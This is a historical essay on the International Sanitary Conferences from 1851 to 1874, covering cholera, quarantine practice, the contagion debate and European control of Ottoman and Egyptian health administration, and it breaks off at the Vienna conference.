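# The International Sanitary Conferences (1851–1938) and the colonial origins of international health law

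## Cholera, quarantine and trade before 1851

The International Sanitary Conferences were fourteen intergovernmental meetings, held between 1851 and 1938, at which diplomats and physicians tried to agree on common rules against cholera, plague and yellow fever. They led to the first international treaties on disease and eventually to the World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948. European states called most of the conferences and wrote most of the rules, which often had to be applied outside Europe, in Egypt, the Ottoman Empire and Persia, and along the routes Muslim pilgrims took to Mecca. This is why historians now treat the conferences as part of the history of both empire and medicine. The standard history is Howard-Jones's *The scientific background of the International Sanitary Conferences, 1851-1938* (1975), which the WHO published.

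For centuries before 1851, Mediterranean ports had held back ships that might carry plague, and each port had its own rules. Cholera reached Europe around 1830 and tested those rules, which nobody had designed for it, at a time when merchants were already losing patience with the delays.

### The disease and its spread

Cholera is a gut infection that people catch by swallowing the bacterium *Vibrio cholerae*, usually in water contaminated with human faeces. Diarrhoea and stomach cramps come on suddenly, and the loss of fluid can kill an untreated patient in less than a day. If the patient's waste gets into a well or river, people who drink from it may fall ill. Travellers can therefore bring the disease to a town, but how many people die there depends heavily on the state of its water and drains. Clean water and an oral vaccine prevent it today. In 1851 the cause was still in dispute, and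 it remained so for decades. The German bacteriologist Robert Koch identified the bacterium in 1883.

Cholera had long been endemic in India. Huber (2020), in *Pandemics and the politics of difference*, dates its first known spread beyond India to the epidemic of 1817–24, which reached China and Indonesia. A second epidemic, from 1826 to 1837, reached Europe and North America, and a third, from 1846 to 1860, passed through Russia to Britain, France and the United States. Historians still dispute the exact dates and routes. By Huber's dating, the delegates met in Paris in 1851 during the third epidemic.

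Governments in western Europe had some warning of the second cholera pandemic. In June 1831 the Royal Academy of Medicine in Paris sent Auguste Gérardin and Paul Gaimard to study cholera in Russia, Prussia and Austria. The disease reached Paris the following year and killed 18,402 people there. It was worst in crowded and dirty quarters, and people linked it to bad housing and sanitation long before anyone could explain the link. Crowds in many cities rioted against quarantine and other government measures.

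Huber argues that cholera was shocking partly because it had appeared in Europe. Many Europeans associated great epidemics with their own past or with regions they considered less civilised. Cholera arrived along the trade routes that were making European merchants rich.

### How quarantine worked

Quarantine means holding ships, people or goods apart for a set time because they may carry disease. Venice and other Italian ports developed it against plague, and health officers later extended it to other diseases, including yellow fever and smallpox. For ships, the procedure began at the port of departure, where they received a bill of health, a certificate stating whether disease was present there. A "clean" bill meant disease was absent, a "foul" bill meant it was present, and a "suspected" or "touched" bill meant the port's condition was in doubt.

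The British rules are the clearest evidence of what happened when a ship arrived, because their opponents described them at length. John Bowring, a free-trade member of Parliament who wanted to abolish quarantine, went through them in an 1844 speech to Parliament (Hansard, *Quarantine laws and regulations*). The master of a ship from the Mediterranean had to hand over a paper naming his port of departure and every port he had touched, or be fined £500. The fine was £200 for disobeying a quarantine officer and £100 for refusing to hoist the required signal. The master then answered 25 preliminary questions and 30 quarantine questions, some with so many parts that Bowring counted 123 replies in all. Ships from the West Indies faced none of this, although yellow fever was common there. Bowring thought this absurd, but it shows that British quarantine was already directed at ships from the east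 before cholera became its main concern.

Health officers divided cargo into "susceptible" goods, such as wool, silk, feathers, cotton, linen and paper, which they believed could carry plague, and "non-susceptible" goods, such as wood, metals and fruit. Workers aired susceptible goods at a lazaret, a quarantine station with storehouses and lodgings. British orders in the Gazette, the government's official journal, sent these goods to a floating lazaret at Standgate Creek or to one on land at Chetney Hill, both in Kent. Tobacco, coffee and cork, for example, had to lie open to the air and be moved from time to time. A ship's own thirty-day quarantine began only after it had unloaded its susceptible goods. Another order in the Gazette shortened this quarantine by ten days for ships with a suspected bill of health.

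At the end of its term the ship received free pratique, which is permission to land people and goods without further health restrictions.

The equivalent on land was the cordon sanitaire, a guarded line that stopped movement between an infected area and a healthy one. Several governments tried cordons against cholera in the 1830s, with poor results. According to Bowring, even Austria gave them up as useless and harmful, while British officials in the Ionian Islands kept them. Bowring was not a neutral witness, but Huber also judges that Mediterranean quarantine in that decade largely failed to stop the disease. One possible reason is that a single infected person who gets through a cordon can contaminate a whole town's water, even if the guards turn back nearly everyone else.

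### One cargo, several detentions

How long a ship had to wait before unloading depended on its bill of health, its destination and, in England, the year. A ship that loaded cotton at Alexandria while the port was free of plague sailed with a clean bill. According to Hansard, the Earl of Darnley told the House of Lords in April 1825 that such a ship would have waited 21 days in England under the old practice, and a ship with a foul bill 40 days. Under the new system, a ship with a foul bill would wait 15 days, and one with a clean bill could unload at once. Darnley was alarmed because some ships carrying Alexandrian cotton had just done so.

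The same ship's clean bill would have been worthless at Marseilles. According to Hansard, Bowring cited the rules of the Marseilles board of health in 1844, which accepted no clean bill from Egypt or Syria, however long those countries had been free of plague. For the rest of the Ottoman Empire, the board required a year and a day since the last case before granting free pratique. The English and French rules here come from different decades, and Bowring picked the Marseilles rule because it looked unreasonable, so the comparison cannot give an exact difference in days. It does show that the two ports disagreed on whether a certificate from Alexandria could ever be trusted.

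Ports could impose quarantine on ships from places whose health controls they distrusted. Hansard records a complaint in the House of Commons in July 1823, made on behalf of Malta, then a British possession, that Genoa and Leghorn (Livorno) had since 1814 treated ships from Malta like ships from North Africa or Turkey. The speaker said this was because the official in charge of health at Malta let people from Turkey land without the usual quarantine, and the Italian ports no longer trusted him. After Britain relaxed its own rules in 1825, ports in the western Mediterranean began to impose punitive delays on British as well as Maltese ships. Delays abroad could thus cancel out the time a state saved by shortening quarantine on its own, which gave even the critics of quarantine a reason to want an international agreement.

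The costs fell first on shipping and trade. A detained ship earned nothing while its owner still had to pay and feed the crew, and the merchant's goods might fall in price before they arrived. Passengers lost weeks and were charged for their detention; one traveller held at Malta in the early 1850s wrote of "the Moloch of Quarantine". Bowring described healthy crews who went into lazarets and died there, and said that the lazarets in Syria generally stood among swamps. He also alleged that officials defended the system because their income depended on it.

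Quarantine still had serious defenders. In the Lords debate of 1825, Lord Holland reminded his colleagues that plague had frequently devastated every country in Europe before quarantine became general, and had been comparatively rare since. The prime minister, the Earl of Liverpool, argued that the laws were stricter than health required and injured trade, but he did not propose abolishing them. The sequence Holland described does not prove that quarantine caused the decline in plague. But a port that wrongly relaxed its rules risked losing far more than a few weeks' trade, so health boards had good reason to be slow to experiment.

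In 1834 P. de Ségur-Dupeyron, the secretary of France's higher council of health, reported to the minister of commerce on the sanitary regulations of the Mediterranean countries. He drew attention to how much their requirements differed and the needless confusion this caused. Histories of the conferences usually start with this report, although the first conference did not meet until 1851. His 1839 *Rapport adressé à S. Exc. le ministre de l'agriculture et du commerce* covers changes to the sanitary rules in a further 147 pages. The French government kept pressing for a common system until it was able to convene a conference.

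### Contagionists and anticontagionists

Agreement on a common quarantine system was difficult because physicians disagreed about how cholera spread. Contagionists held that people or goods carried it from place to place, so they wanted to keep the infected out with quarantine and cordons. Anticontagionists blamed local air, soil or filth, and their remedy was to clean the town. Many of them believed in miasmas, which Mateos Jiménez (2005), in *Actas de las Conferencias Sanitarias Internacionales (1851-1938)*, describes as vapours from decaying organic matter that were thought to cause epidemics when climate and soil were favourable.

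The choice between controlling disease at the border and controlling it at its source recurs throughout the history of the conferences, and an early form of it appeared before 1851. Border control keeps disease out of a protected territory, while control at the source reduces it where it arises, for instance by providing clean water where cholera is endemic.

Mediterranean governments, which had inherited their methods from the centuries of plague, generally believed in contagion, while sanitary reformers in Britain and northern Europe considered those methods out of date. Mateos Jiménez adds that the division was also political, with conservatives favouring quarantine and the theory of contagion and liberals opposing both. He notes that the miasma theory suited countries that depended on trade.

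Britain had political and commercial reasons to favour the anticontagionist view of cholera. If the disease arose from the filth of a particular town, there was no reason to detain ships from India, and the duty to act fell on whoever governed the town. If people carried cholera, every ship from an infected port was suspect, and other governments could ask Britain, which ruled much of India, what it was doing to keep infected travellers from leaving a region where the disease was endemic. Britain also had the largest interest in fast passage from India. Huber writes that Britain pressed hard for the anticontagionist view in line with these interests. Her evidence comes largely from later in the century, but the incentive already existed in the 1840s.

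The anticontagionists had a stake in their theory, but they also had real observations to support it. Ségur-Dupeyron himself reported that physicians who had studied plague generally agreed it could lie hidden in the body for at most fifteen days. If so, detaining passengers and crew for forty days made little sense, and only the belief that goods carried infection could justify it. Bowring attacked this belief too. He had asked for an official count of people in British lazarets who had caught plague after handling susceptible goods, and there were none. This is good evidence that airing cotton in Kent served no purpose, but weaker evidence about plague in general, since the goods had already spent weeks at sea.

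Bowring also gave death rates from the plague of 1835 in Alexandria: 5 in 1,000 among the English, French, Russians and Germans, 12 among the Turks, 61 among Egyptian peasants and 84 among the city's black population. He concluded that poverty and dirt produced the disease. The figures fit his conclusion, but they would also fit a contagious disease that well-off households could avoid by isolating themselves.

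Contagionists and anticontagionists were each partly right about cholera. Travellers do carry it, as the contagionists argued. The anticontagionists were wrong about the cause, but the drains and clean streets they called for addressed the conditions in which cholera kills, which quarantine did not.

### Capitulations and conventions

The capitulations, agreements that gave Europeans legal and commercial privileges inside the Ottoman Empire, helped shape what the conferences could do. The most important legal privilege was that a European accused of an offence generally answered to his own consul instead of an Ottoman court. This made it hard for the Ottoman authorities to punish Europeans who broke quarantine, and quarantine depends on such punishment. In 1844 Bowring referred to official correspondence that claimed no European's life was safe under the Ottoman interpretation of the quarantine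 laws and asked the British ambassador to step in. Bowring disliked quarantine but found the Ottoman interpretation quite natural. One way round the difficulty was to give foreign powers seats on the sanitary councils that ran quarantine in Ottoman ports. Huber sees the conferences' later proposals as an extension of the capitulations because they gave outside powers a further say over what happened on Ottoman territory.

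The other was the difference between signing a treaty and ratifying it. A treaty on disease control was called a sanitary convention. Delegates sign a convention at the end of a conference to accept the text they have negotiated, but it binds only the states whose governments then ratify it, which means formally consenting to be bound. Years can pass between the two steps, and some states never take the second, so a long list of signatures is poor evidence that a rule was in force. Delegates of 41 states signed the convention of 1912, for example, but Mateos Jiménez reports that thirteen of those states had still not ratified it in July 1922.

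### The fourteen conferences

The printed proceedings of the conferences run to 7,958 pages. Most of the details in the table below come from Mateos Jiménez's summary of them. Seven of the fourteen conferences met in Paris. The first convention that all the states present accepted came forty-one years after the first conference. The 1885 conference met in Rome, although Huber puts it in Vienna.

| Year | City | Main disease | Result |
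|---|---|---|---|
| 1851 | Paris | Cholera, plague, yellow fever | Draft convention, with 137 articles of draft regulations |
| 1859 | Paris | Chiefly cholera | Amended draft; eight states signed |
| 1866 | Constantinople | Cholera | Findings on how cholera spreads; advice to act close to its source; no convention |
| 1874 | Vienna | Cholera | Choice between inspection with disinfection and quarantine; no convention |
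| 1881 | Washington | Yellow fever | Debate on bills of health and ship inspection; no convention |
| 1885 | Rome | Cholera, yellow fever | Delegates adjourned and never resumed; no convention |
| 1892 | Venice | Cholera | First convention, on ships in the Suez Canal |
| 1893 | Dresden | Cholera | Convention on measures during epidemics; ten states signed at once, nine waited |
| 1894 | Paris | Cholera | Convention on the Mecca pilgrimage and the Persian Gulf |
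| 1897 | Venice | Plague | Convention, chiefly on ships entering the Suez Canal from the Red Sea |
| 1903 | Paris | Cholera, plague, yellow fever | Revision of the four earlier conventions; proposal for a permanent office in Paris |
| 1911–12 | Paris | Cholera, plague, yellow fever | Revised convention; 41 states signed |
| 1926 | Paris | The same three, with typhus and smallpox | Revised convention; more than fifty states took part |
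| 1938 | Paris | No single disease | Unanimous decision to dissolve the international quarantine council in Egypt |

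## The first two conferences, 1851 and 1859

A French consul at Malta named Gautier suggested an international congress on quarantine, and the French foreign minister, Count Molé, took up the idea in 1838. According to *Les six Conférences sanitaires internationales de 1851 à 1885* (Hillemand and Ségal, 2013), France planned to hold it in 1839, but diplomatic crises delayed it by twelve years. The conference opened in Paris in late July 1851 and closed on 19 January 1852, after 48 sessions.

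Twelve states took part in the 1851 conference: Austria, Britain, France, Greece, the Ottoman Empire, the Papal States, Portugal, Russia, Sardinia, Spain, Tuscany and the Two Sicilies (southern Italy and Sicily). Each sent a diplomat and a physician. Rangel de Almeida (2012), in *The 1851 International Sanitary Conference and the Construction of an International Sphere*, finds that governments chose delegates whose views suited their own. But the delegates had no precedent and made their own rules, which gave them a good deal of independence. They sometimes went further than their governments would later accept.

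### Whether to quarantine for cholera

The delegates first tried to settle how long quarantine should last for plague and yellow fever. Cholera was harder because they disagreed about whether quarantine did any good against it. The French physician, Mêlier, thought that no known measure could keep cholera out, and the conference at first left it off the list of quarantine diseases and recommended cleanliness and ventilation instead. The French diplomat, David, then persuaded the delegates to reverse this. They agreed to let states impose a quarantine of observation when cholera was confirmed, detaining a ship to see whether anyone on board fell ill.

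Britain had both commercial and medical reasons to want less quarantine. Since 1845 it had given free pratique to ships from the Ottoman Empire with clean bills of health, which its merchants found very profitable. Its medical delegate, John Sutherland, came from the General Board of Health, where the sanitary reformer Edwin Chadwick wanted to replace quarantine with cleaner towns as far as possible. Still, Rangel de Almeida finds that the liberal trading states supported keeping quarantine in the Mediterranean and worked to limit its use, rather than asking the conference to abolish it.

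Spain wanted stricter rules. Its government argued that a long coastline and a climate favourable to certain diseases left the country exposed, and that cholera had broken out only after Spain relaxed its quarantine. Austria wanted to keep its existing precautions against ships from the east, and its delegates considered Ottoman health controls too imperfect to justify free pratique.

The historian Erwin Ackerknecht linked views on quarantine to political ideology, with liberals opposing it, while Peter Baldwin gave more weight to a country's location. Rangel de Almeida thinks both explanations are too simple. The French delegates Mêlier and David disagreed about cholera even though they represented the same government and coastline, which supports this view.

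### The draft convention and regulations

The conference produced a draft convention of 11 articles and draft regulations of 137 articles, which set out the details. They limited health measures to plague, yellow fever and cholera, so a port would no longer be able to detain a ship for any other disease. The regulations also replaced the existing bills of health with one standard form, which could only be clean or foul, and dropped the intermediate "suspected" and "touched" bills. Local health authorities would have to inspect the ship, its crew, passengers, bedding, food and water in the 48 hours before departure.

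The length of quarantine was to depend on each disease's incubation period, with a maximum of seven days for yellow fever. Ships from the Levant, the eastern Mediterranean, had to wait 8 to 10 days, including the voyage, before they could land people and goods. A fast steamer would therefore have to wait on arrival, while a slow ship might not.

Other provisions required a doctor on board steamers and sorted cargo into common classes by risk of infection. Delegates also wanted lighter punishments for breaking quarantine, including an end to the death penalty. Central governments were to take control of health authorities, which would have weakened the local boards that had long set their own rules in ports such as Marseilles.

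### A common policy for "the Orient"

The delegates also planned to reform health administration in "the Orient", by which they mostly meant Turkey and Egypt. Before the conference, France had asked the other governments whether ships from there could now receive free pratique throughout Europe. It had good medical grounds for asking, since the sanitary council in Constantinople supervised 63 local health offices and, according to medical reports, the last plague outbreak in Egypt was in 1844. Since 1847 France had also stationed its own physicians in six Ottoman cities to report on disease.

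A commission of seven delegates presented its plan in November 1851. It proposed free pratique for the whole Levant if the Ottoman government accepted a long list of conditions:

- The Sultan would issue a law confirming the Constantinople council, with equal numbers of Ottoman and foreign members, all with votes.
- A new council in Alexandria would follow the same model, under the authority of Constantinople.
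- Doctors and inspectors in the Egyptian health service would need degrees from European universities.
- Turkey would complete four quarantine stations and begin two more.
- A penal code and a special tribunal would deal with people who broke the rules.
- European governments would station 26 doctors in the empire, six of them in Egypt and four in Syria. They would answer only to their own governments.

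Egypt had the most to lose but had no delegate in Paris. Foreign consuls had run a health council in Alexandria, founded in 1831, and had often given European ships free pratique (permission to enter port) while detaining Ottoman ships under the same conditions. Egypt took over the council in 1840 and excluded the consuls. When it readmitted foreign delegates in 1843, it let them advise but not vote, and the commission wanted to give them votes.

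European states would not accept similar interference at home. The conference considered giving foreign consuls advisory seats on local health boards in Europe, but left each state to decide whether to allow it. Nineteen delegates voted against a proposed court of foreign consuls to settle quarantine disputes, and only the Spanish and British delegates supported it. France had proposed the court, but David eventually opposed it because, as the British delegates reported, France would not accept foreign jurisdiction on its territory. A special tribunal for the Ottoman Empire met much less resistance, though Ménis, the Austrian physician, objected that it overstepped the respect due to the Ottoman government.

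Rangel de Almeida argues that the Ottomans also stood to gain. Faster voyages would have helped their merchants and brought in more customs revenue, and other governments would have paid for the new doctors. The Russian physician, Rosenberger, pointed out that the Constantinople council had itself asked the Sultan for a penal code and tribunal. But foreign delegates sat on that council too, so its request is weak evidence of what Ottoman officials wanted.

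Delegates at the conference described the Ottoman Empire as a breeding ground from which cholera entered Europe. According to Ersoy, Gungor and Akpinar's *International Sanitary Conferences from the Ottoman perspective (1851–1938)*, the Ottoman physician there, Bartoletti, replied that cholera had reached Turkey in 1830, before the empire had any defences, and that the quarantine system dated only from 1838. After touring the empire's Asian border, he had concluded that Indian pilgrims brought cholera by way of the Red Sea and passed it on to Ottoman pilgrims at Mecca. This defended the Ottoman record by directing suspicion towards India and the pilgrimage.

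Bartoletti also confirmed that plague had disappeared from the empire, which was the main argument for free pratique. He sat on the commission that proposed the reforms, so he helped write the plan for foreign votes and doctors. The plan also placed Alexandria's health council under Constantinople, which suited his government because it wanted the convention to treat Egypt as part of the Ottoman Empire.

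### Signature and ratification

The delegates' approval of the drafts did not bind their governments. France then made agreement harder by adding an article that joined the convention and regulations into a single treaty, which governments had to accept unchanged or reject. Britain objected that it had sent its delegates to discuss improvements to quarantine, not to conclude a treaty. The Pope's title was another difficulty, because an act of 1848 allowed Britain to deal with him only as a ruler of territory. The government's lawyers therefore wanted the treaty to call him "Sovereign of the Roman States".

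Several governments also objected to what the drafts contained. Rangel de Almeida reconstructs their complaints from diplomatic correspondence:

| State | Main objections, 1852–53 |
|---|---|
| Britain | Longer delays for ships from the Levant, unknown port charges, elaborate inspections before departure |
| Spain | Too little protection against yellow fever and cholera |
| Austria | Seventeen changes, including exemption from quarantine for steamers of officially recognised companies |
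| Russia | Wanted five years of voluntary application and freedom to take other measures during epidemics |
| Two Sicilies | Did not want to build the quarantine station required of it |
| Tuscany | Cost and inconvenience to trade; the French procedure for signing |

The British complaint about delays came largely from Malta, where ships from Egypt waited three days and ships from Turkey 24 hours. The draft treaty required 8 to 10 days. Sir William Reid, the governor, feared that ships would bypass Malta for Trieste, because the required time would pass during the longer voyage. Britain would also have had to stop giving free pratique to ships from the Levant until the new network of European doctors was in place. The General Board of Health supported the treaty throughout, but the Board of Trade changed its mind and advised against it in January 1853, although it knew that British ships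 might face harsher treatment abroad as a result.

Accounts differ on how many states joined the treaty. Hillemand and Ségal list France, Portugal and Sardinia as the three signatories. Rangel de Almeida adds the Ottoman Empire, and in one place says that all four ratified. Ersoy and colleagues give five ratifications without naming the states. Anthony Perrier, the British diplomat at the conference, reported in July 1852 that Portugal and Sardinia had ratified, while Greece and the Ottoman Empire were waiting for the great powers. The Sultan approved new quarantine regulations that December, but these were domestic and do not show that he ratified the treaty. Only France, Portugal and Sardinia appear in both Hillemand and Ségal's list and Rangel de Almeida's.

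A common Mediterranean system could not work with so few members. A ship that followed the new rules could still face different ones at its next port in Spain, Austria or British Malta. Portugal and the new Kingdom of Italy, which had succeeded Sardinia, withdrew in 1865.

### The diplomats' conference of 1859

France tried again in 1859, this time bringing together diplomats without physicians to turn the earlier drafts into a treaty that governments would ratify. Hillemand and Ségal explain that the great obstacle had been the uniform regulations, which conflicted with each country's established practice. The plan was to drop the regulations' 137 articles, move their essential points into the convention and leave each state more freedom. This required concessions from governments, and France evidently saw no need for another medical debate.

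The negotiations lasted five months. According to Ersoy and colleagues, the participants called for compulsory quarantine of ships from ports with cholera, along with town hygiene and the reporting of deaths before burial. Eight states signed the amended draft, by Mateos Jiménez's count, but none ratified it. France and Sardinia went to war with Austria that year, and Hillemand and Ségal blame the war for the failure to reach a lasting agreement. The war also began the unification of Italy, and within two years Tuscany, the Two Sicilies and Sardinia no longer existed as separate states.

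Some of the same measures appeared in the Ottoman Empire, where documents from March 1860 required officials to register deaths, report diseases to the quarantine administration and keep the streets clean. The requirements may have followed from the discussions in Paris, although the empire had its own reasons for adopting them.

By 1859 there was also new evidence about cholera. In 1854 the anatomist Filippo Pacini examined the intestines of people who had died of it in Florence and found large numbers of a tiny organism, which he called a vibrio. He argued that it caused the disease. The London physician John Snow had proposed in 1849 that people swallowed the agent of cholera, often in contaminated water. In 1855 he published a comparison of households in south London supplied by two water companies. One company drew from a stretch of the Thames polluted by London's sewage, while the other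 had moved its intake upstream. Cholera killed far more people in the houses that received the polluted water.

The diplomats of 1859 did not mention either man's work. None of them was a physician, and most medical authorities had not accepted the work anyway. Pacini had identified the cholera organism almost thirty years before Koch, in Florence, the capital of Tuscany, which had sent delegates to Paris in 1851.

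### Ignorance or interest

Howard-Jones called the first conference a fiasco. In a passage quoted by Rangel de Almeida, he argued that ignorance of the causes of disease was "an insuperable barrier to international agreement". *The globalization of public health*, a history of the first century of health diplomacy, similarly credits germ theory with helping diplomats write better-informed rules.

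The delegates knew too little about cholera to agree whether quarantine worked against it, so they let each state decide whether to use it. Spain's complaint that the rules were too weak also rested on a medical judgement that nobody could then test properly. If governments had accepted Snow's findings, they would have had good reason to put clean water ahead of detaining ships.

The rival explanation is that states put their own interests first. Rangel de Almeida traces it to the historian W. F. Bynum, who argued that the conferences served powerful industrial countries. The objections of 1852–53 give this explanation considerable support. Britain was mainly concerned about delays to ships from the Levant. Quarantine on that route was chiefly a precaution against plague, so a better understanding of cholera would not have removed the delays. The Two Sicilies did not want to pay for a quarantine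 station, and Austria wanted an exemption for its steamers. France, Portugal and Sardinia signed even though they knew no more about cholera than the states that refused.

Concern about sovereignty, as well as commercial interest, shaped the negotiations. Russia wanted freedom to act during epidemics, and most delegates rejected a court of foreign consuls because they did not want foreigners judging cases on their territory. Dropping the uniform regulations in 1859 was an attempt to meet this concern, and eight states signed the looser draft.

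Ignorance therefore explains the compromise on cholera better than it explains the refusal to ratify. The Rome conference still ended without a convention two years after Koch's discovery, which suggests that ignorance was not the only obstacle to agreement.

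## Four conferences and the turn to the East, 1866–1885

In the spring of 1865 cholera broke out among the pilgrims at Mecca. Huber puts the dead at about 15,000. According to Ersoy and colleagues, Adrien Proust, a French physician and later a leading figure at the conferences, wrote of 30,000 corpses, but historians generally use the lower figure. Returning pilgrims carried the disease to Egypt, and ships from Egypt spread it to ports around the Mediterranean.

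Delegates at the first two conferences had mostly tried to shorten and standardize quarantine in Mediterranean ports. After 1865, governments wanted to know where cholera came from and where east of Europe they could stop it.

### The pilgrimage and the steamship

Muslims from many countries gather in Mecca for the same few days each year and then return home. Mecca is in the Hejaz, the western part of Arabia, which then belonged to the Ottoman Empire. A single infected group could contaminate water that people from a dozen other places drank, and the survivors might take the infection home. Proust blamed the corpses, which he described as heaped on top of sacrificed sheep, though contaminated water is a likelier cause of an outbreak on that scale. He also complained that the conservatism of Mecca's inhabitants had prevented proper sanitary measures.

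Pilgrims had made this journey for centuries, but in the 1860s they began to travel much faster. Cholera usually shows itself within five days of infection. A caravan from Mecca to Cairo took more than a month, so anyone who left Mecca infected would fall ill on the road and normally die or recover well before reaching Cairo. Long voyages under sail had the same effect. Huber reports that people called this delay a "natural quarantine".

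Steamships removed most of the delay. A steamer could go from Jeddah, the port for Mecca, to Suez in a few days, and a railway then took passengers across Egypt to Alexandria, where they could board another ship. A pilgrim who had drunk contaminated water on his last day in the Hejaz might still feel well when he landed at Suez. A hygiene report presented to the 1866 conference described cholera as spreading "with all the rapidity of steamships and railway".

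However, cholera had already reached western Europe twice before pilgrims travelled by steamer in large numbers, so steam did not create the danger. One of those epidemics had come through Russia, a route that a barrier in the Red Sea would not have blocked. But the deaths of 1865 were recent, and the path of the disease from Mecca to the Mediterranean was unusually easy to trace.

### Constantinople, 1866

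France proposed a new conference, and the Ottoman government agreed to hold it in Constantinople. The foreign minister, Ali Pasha, opened it at Galatasaray on 13 February 1866. It met for 44 sessions and closed on 26 September. Physicians, absent from the 1859 conference, took part again. Salih Efendi, the Ottoman chief physician, chaired the meetings, and his deputy was Bartoletti, who had represented the empire at the 1851 Paris conference.

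Ersoy and colleagues count eighteen participating states. Egypt, which had no delegate in 1851, now sent Salem Bey. Persia sent the diplomat Malkom Khan and the physician Sawas Efendi. Most of the other delegates represented European governments.

The conference concluded that cholera originated in India, where it was always present, and that people carried it from there to the rest of the world. These conclusions shaped the conferences that followed. Bartoletti had argued in 1851 that Indian pilgrims brought cholera to Mecca by way of the Red Sea, and the events of 1865 made his case much stronger. The disease appeared in the Hejaz, then in Egypt, then in the Mediterranean ports, the order in which travellers would have reached them. This pattern was hard to explain by local air or soil, because conditions in each place would have had to turn bad just as the ships arrived.

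This was a limited victory for the contagionists. The delegates had shown that cholera moved with people, but they did not know what caused it. Huber notes that historians still disagree about whether the nineteenth-century epidemics even began in India, and that one, Srabani Sen, has called their Indian origin a myth.

The Persian delegates accepted that cholera came from India. They wanted the length of quarantine to match the disease's incubation period and health officers to disinfect clothing. Both proposals were sensible by the standards of the time, but European delegates treated the Persians with condescension. Malkom Khan, a diplomat and publicist who later became known in Iran as a constitutional reformer, answered them in kind. He said they should not be surprised if he had trouble grasping their statements: "I come from the centre of Asia." He hoped that this origin would earn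 him some leniency at a European conference, which would only heighten their superiority. The conference he called European was held in the Ottoman capital under an Ottoman chairman.

### The plan to close the Arabian ports

The French delegation wanted emergency measures in place before the next pilgrimage, even if the scientific debate was unfinished. The pilgrimage was due in late April, about ten weeks after the conference opened. France's medical delegate, Antoine Fauvel, suggested that the Ottoman government send members of its health commission to the Hejaz to report on the pilgrims' condition, and that a few warships close off the sea traffic.

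As Howard-Jones describes the proposal, an outbreak among the pilgrims would temporarily halt all sea traffic from the Arabian ports to Egypt, though pilgrims could still leave by land with the caravans. By using warships to close the sea route, the plan would have restored the delay that steamships had removed. The desert journey would take long enough for any infection to appear, and pilgrims who did not make it would have to stay in Arabia until the outbreak was over.

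British, Russian, Persian and Ottoman delegates resisted for different reasons. Britain ruled millions of Muslims in India, and British ships carried many of the pilgrims. Russia and Persia would have had subjects stranded in a foreign country. The Ottoman government would have had to strand pilgrims in the holiest region of Islam, whose protection was one of the Sultan's chief claims to religious authority. France also had Muslim subjects, in Algeria, so having pilgrims did not alone determine a state's position.

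There was also a serious medical objection to the plan. Closing the ports would have given Egypt and Europe some protection, but it would have kept healthy pilgrims beside sick ones in a place short of water, where they were more likely to catch the disease. Ersoy and colleagues judge that the whole discussion at Constantinople was about stopping cholera from spreading to Europe, with little attention to eliminating it, and the French proposal fits that description well.

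### From India to the Red Sea

If cholera started in India, the obvious place to act was there. Clean water and drains in Indian towns would have reduced the disease at its source and saved lives in a country that suffered from it every year. Failing that, doctors in Bombay and Calcutta could have examined passengers before they embarked. Either measure needed the consent of Britain, which governed the towns and the ports. Huber writes that Britain blocked meaningful intervention in India, and that this is partly why so many of the conferences' proposals dealt with Ottoman territory instead. The delegates could recommend measures but had no means of making Britain carry them out.

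Ships sailing from India to Jeddah or Suez had to pass through Bab el-Mandeb, the narrow strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. The conference's first proposal was a very large quarantine station there, to hold pilgrims from India and other eastern countries before they entered the Red Sea. If cholera still broke out in the Hejaz, pilgrims would have to go to a second station on their way home, and those who did not could not cross Egypt towards Europe. The conference also proposed stations on the Ottoman border with Persia and special measures for the Persian Gulf.

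These measures were still border controls, although delegates in 1866 described them as acting near the source of the disease. A station at Bab el-Mandeb moved Europe's health frontier thousands of kilometres to the south-east, onto land and water that belonged to other people, but it could not reduce cholera in India.

France had been moving in this direction for some time because of plague. The American physician James Cabell, a delegate to the Washington conference of 1881, quotes a French minister's report of 1849 in *A Brief Historical Notice of the Origin and Progress of International Hygiene*, a paper he gave after the conference. The minister explained that countries had previously organised their defences only along their own coasts. France now thought it simpler and more logical to extend its surveillance to the countries where the disease began, and had posted physicians in Turkey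 and Egypt to do so. This was consistent with European physicians' belief that plague came from there. Cholera came from somewhere else, but the physicians, the health councils and the habit of supervising them were already in the Ottoman Empire.

The capitulations also made the Ottoman Empire easier for foreign powers to use. E. D. Dickson, a British physician who attended the 1866 conference, wrote in an 1878 letter reprinted by Cabell that the Constantinople health council had foreign members because of the legal privileges foreigners held. Both foreign and Ottoman members could vote, and the council decided by majority. According to Cabell, the Ottoman delegate signed the Paris convention but his government never ratified it, though this point is disputed. The lack of ratification made little practical difference to the council, which continued to work under rules almost identical to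 the convention's.

Dickson also mentioned that, except in great emergencies, the council's decisions needed the Ottoman government's approval before they took effect. Foreign delegates could therefore outvote the Ottoman members and still not get their way.

European distrust of local officials does not fully explain the demand for outside control. Cabell reports that several European governments sent commissions to Egypt in the 1840s and early 1850s to examine how it managed quarantine, and that these commissions gave very favourable accounts of how faithfully the Egyptians enforced the rules. Foreigners had no vote on the Alexandria board at the time. The earlier consular board had given the Egyptians more reason for distrust. When the Egyptian government asked it to dismiss an employee who had insulted the government in an official report, the consuls refused, arguing that Egypt could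 object to an appointment but had no right to dismiss anyone.

Most of the cost of the new arrangements was to fall on the Ottoman Empire and Egypt, and most of the delay on pilgrims. Over the protests of Muslim delegates, many Western delegates saw no difficulty in a compulsory quarantine of fifteen days for people returning from Mecca. Huber points out that the same conferences heard constant complaints about quarantine as an expensive and outdated practice. Governments that thought ten days at Malta ruinous for a merchant ship were willing to impose fifteen on pilgrims, who had no shipping companies to speak for them. (Conditions in the stations are a matter for a later section.)

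There were still reasonable arguments for controls in the Red Sea. A narrow strait is a practical place to examine ships, and crowded pilgrim vessels did carry cholera. The Ottomans also stood to gain, since their subjects in the Hejaz and Egypt were among the first exposed to any infection from India. Huber warns against seeing the Ottoman state only as a victim, because it became important in carrying out the international measures and used them to defend its territory. At Constantinople, many states also accepted that the empire was responsible for shipping and quarantine in the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. The arrangement offered much less to India, whose inhabitants would face travel restrictions and get no help with the disease at home.

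### Vienna, 1874

Cholera broke out in Russia in 1869 and spread across central Europe within four years, so Russia proposed a conference to settle standard quarantine rules. The Ottoman government had meanwhile suggested a conference on plague, but the delegates who met in Vienna in the summer of 1874 dealt with cholera. They accepted two systems, after governments had failed for more than twenty years to agree on one.

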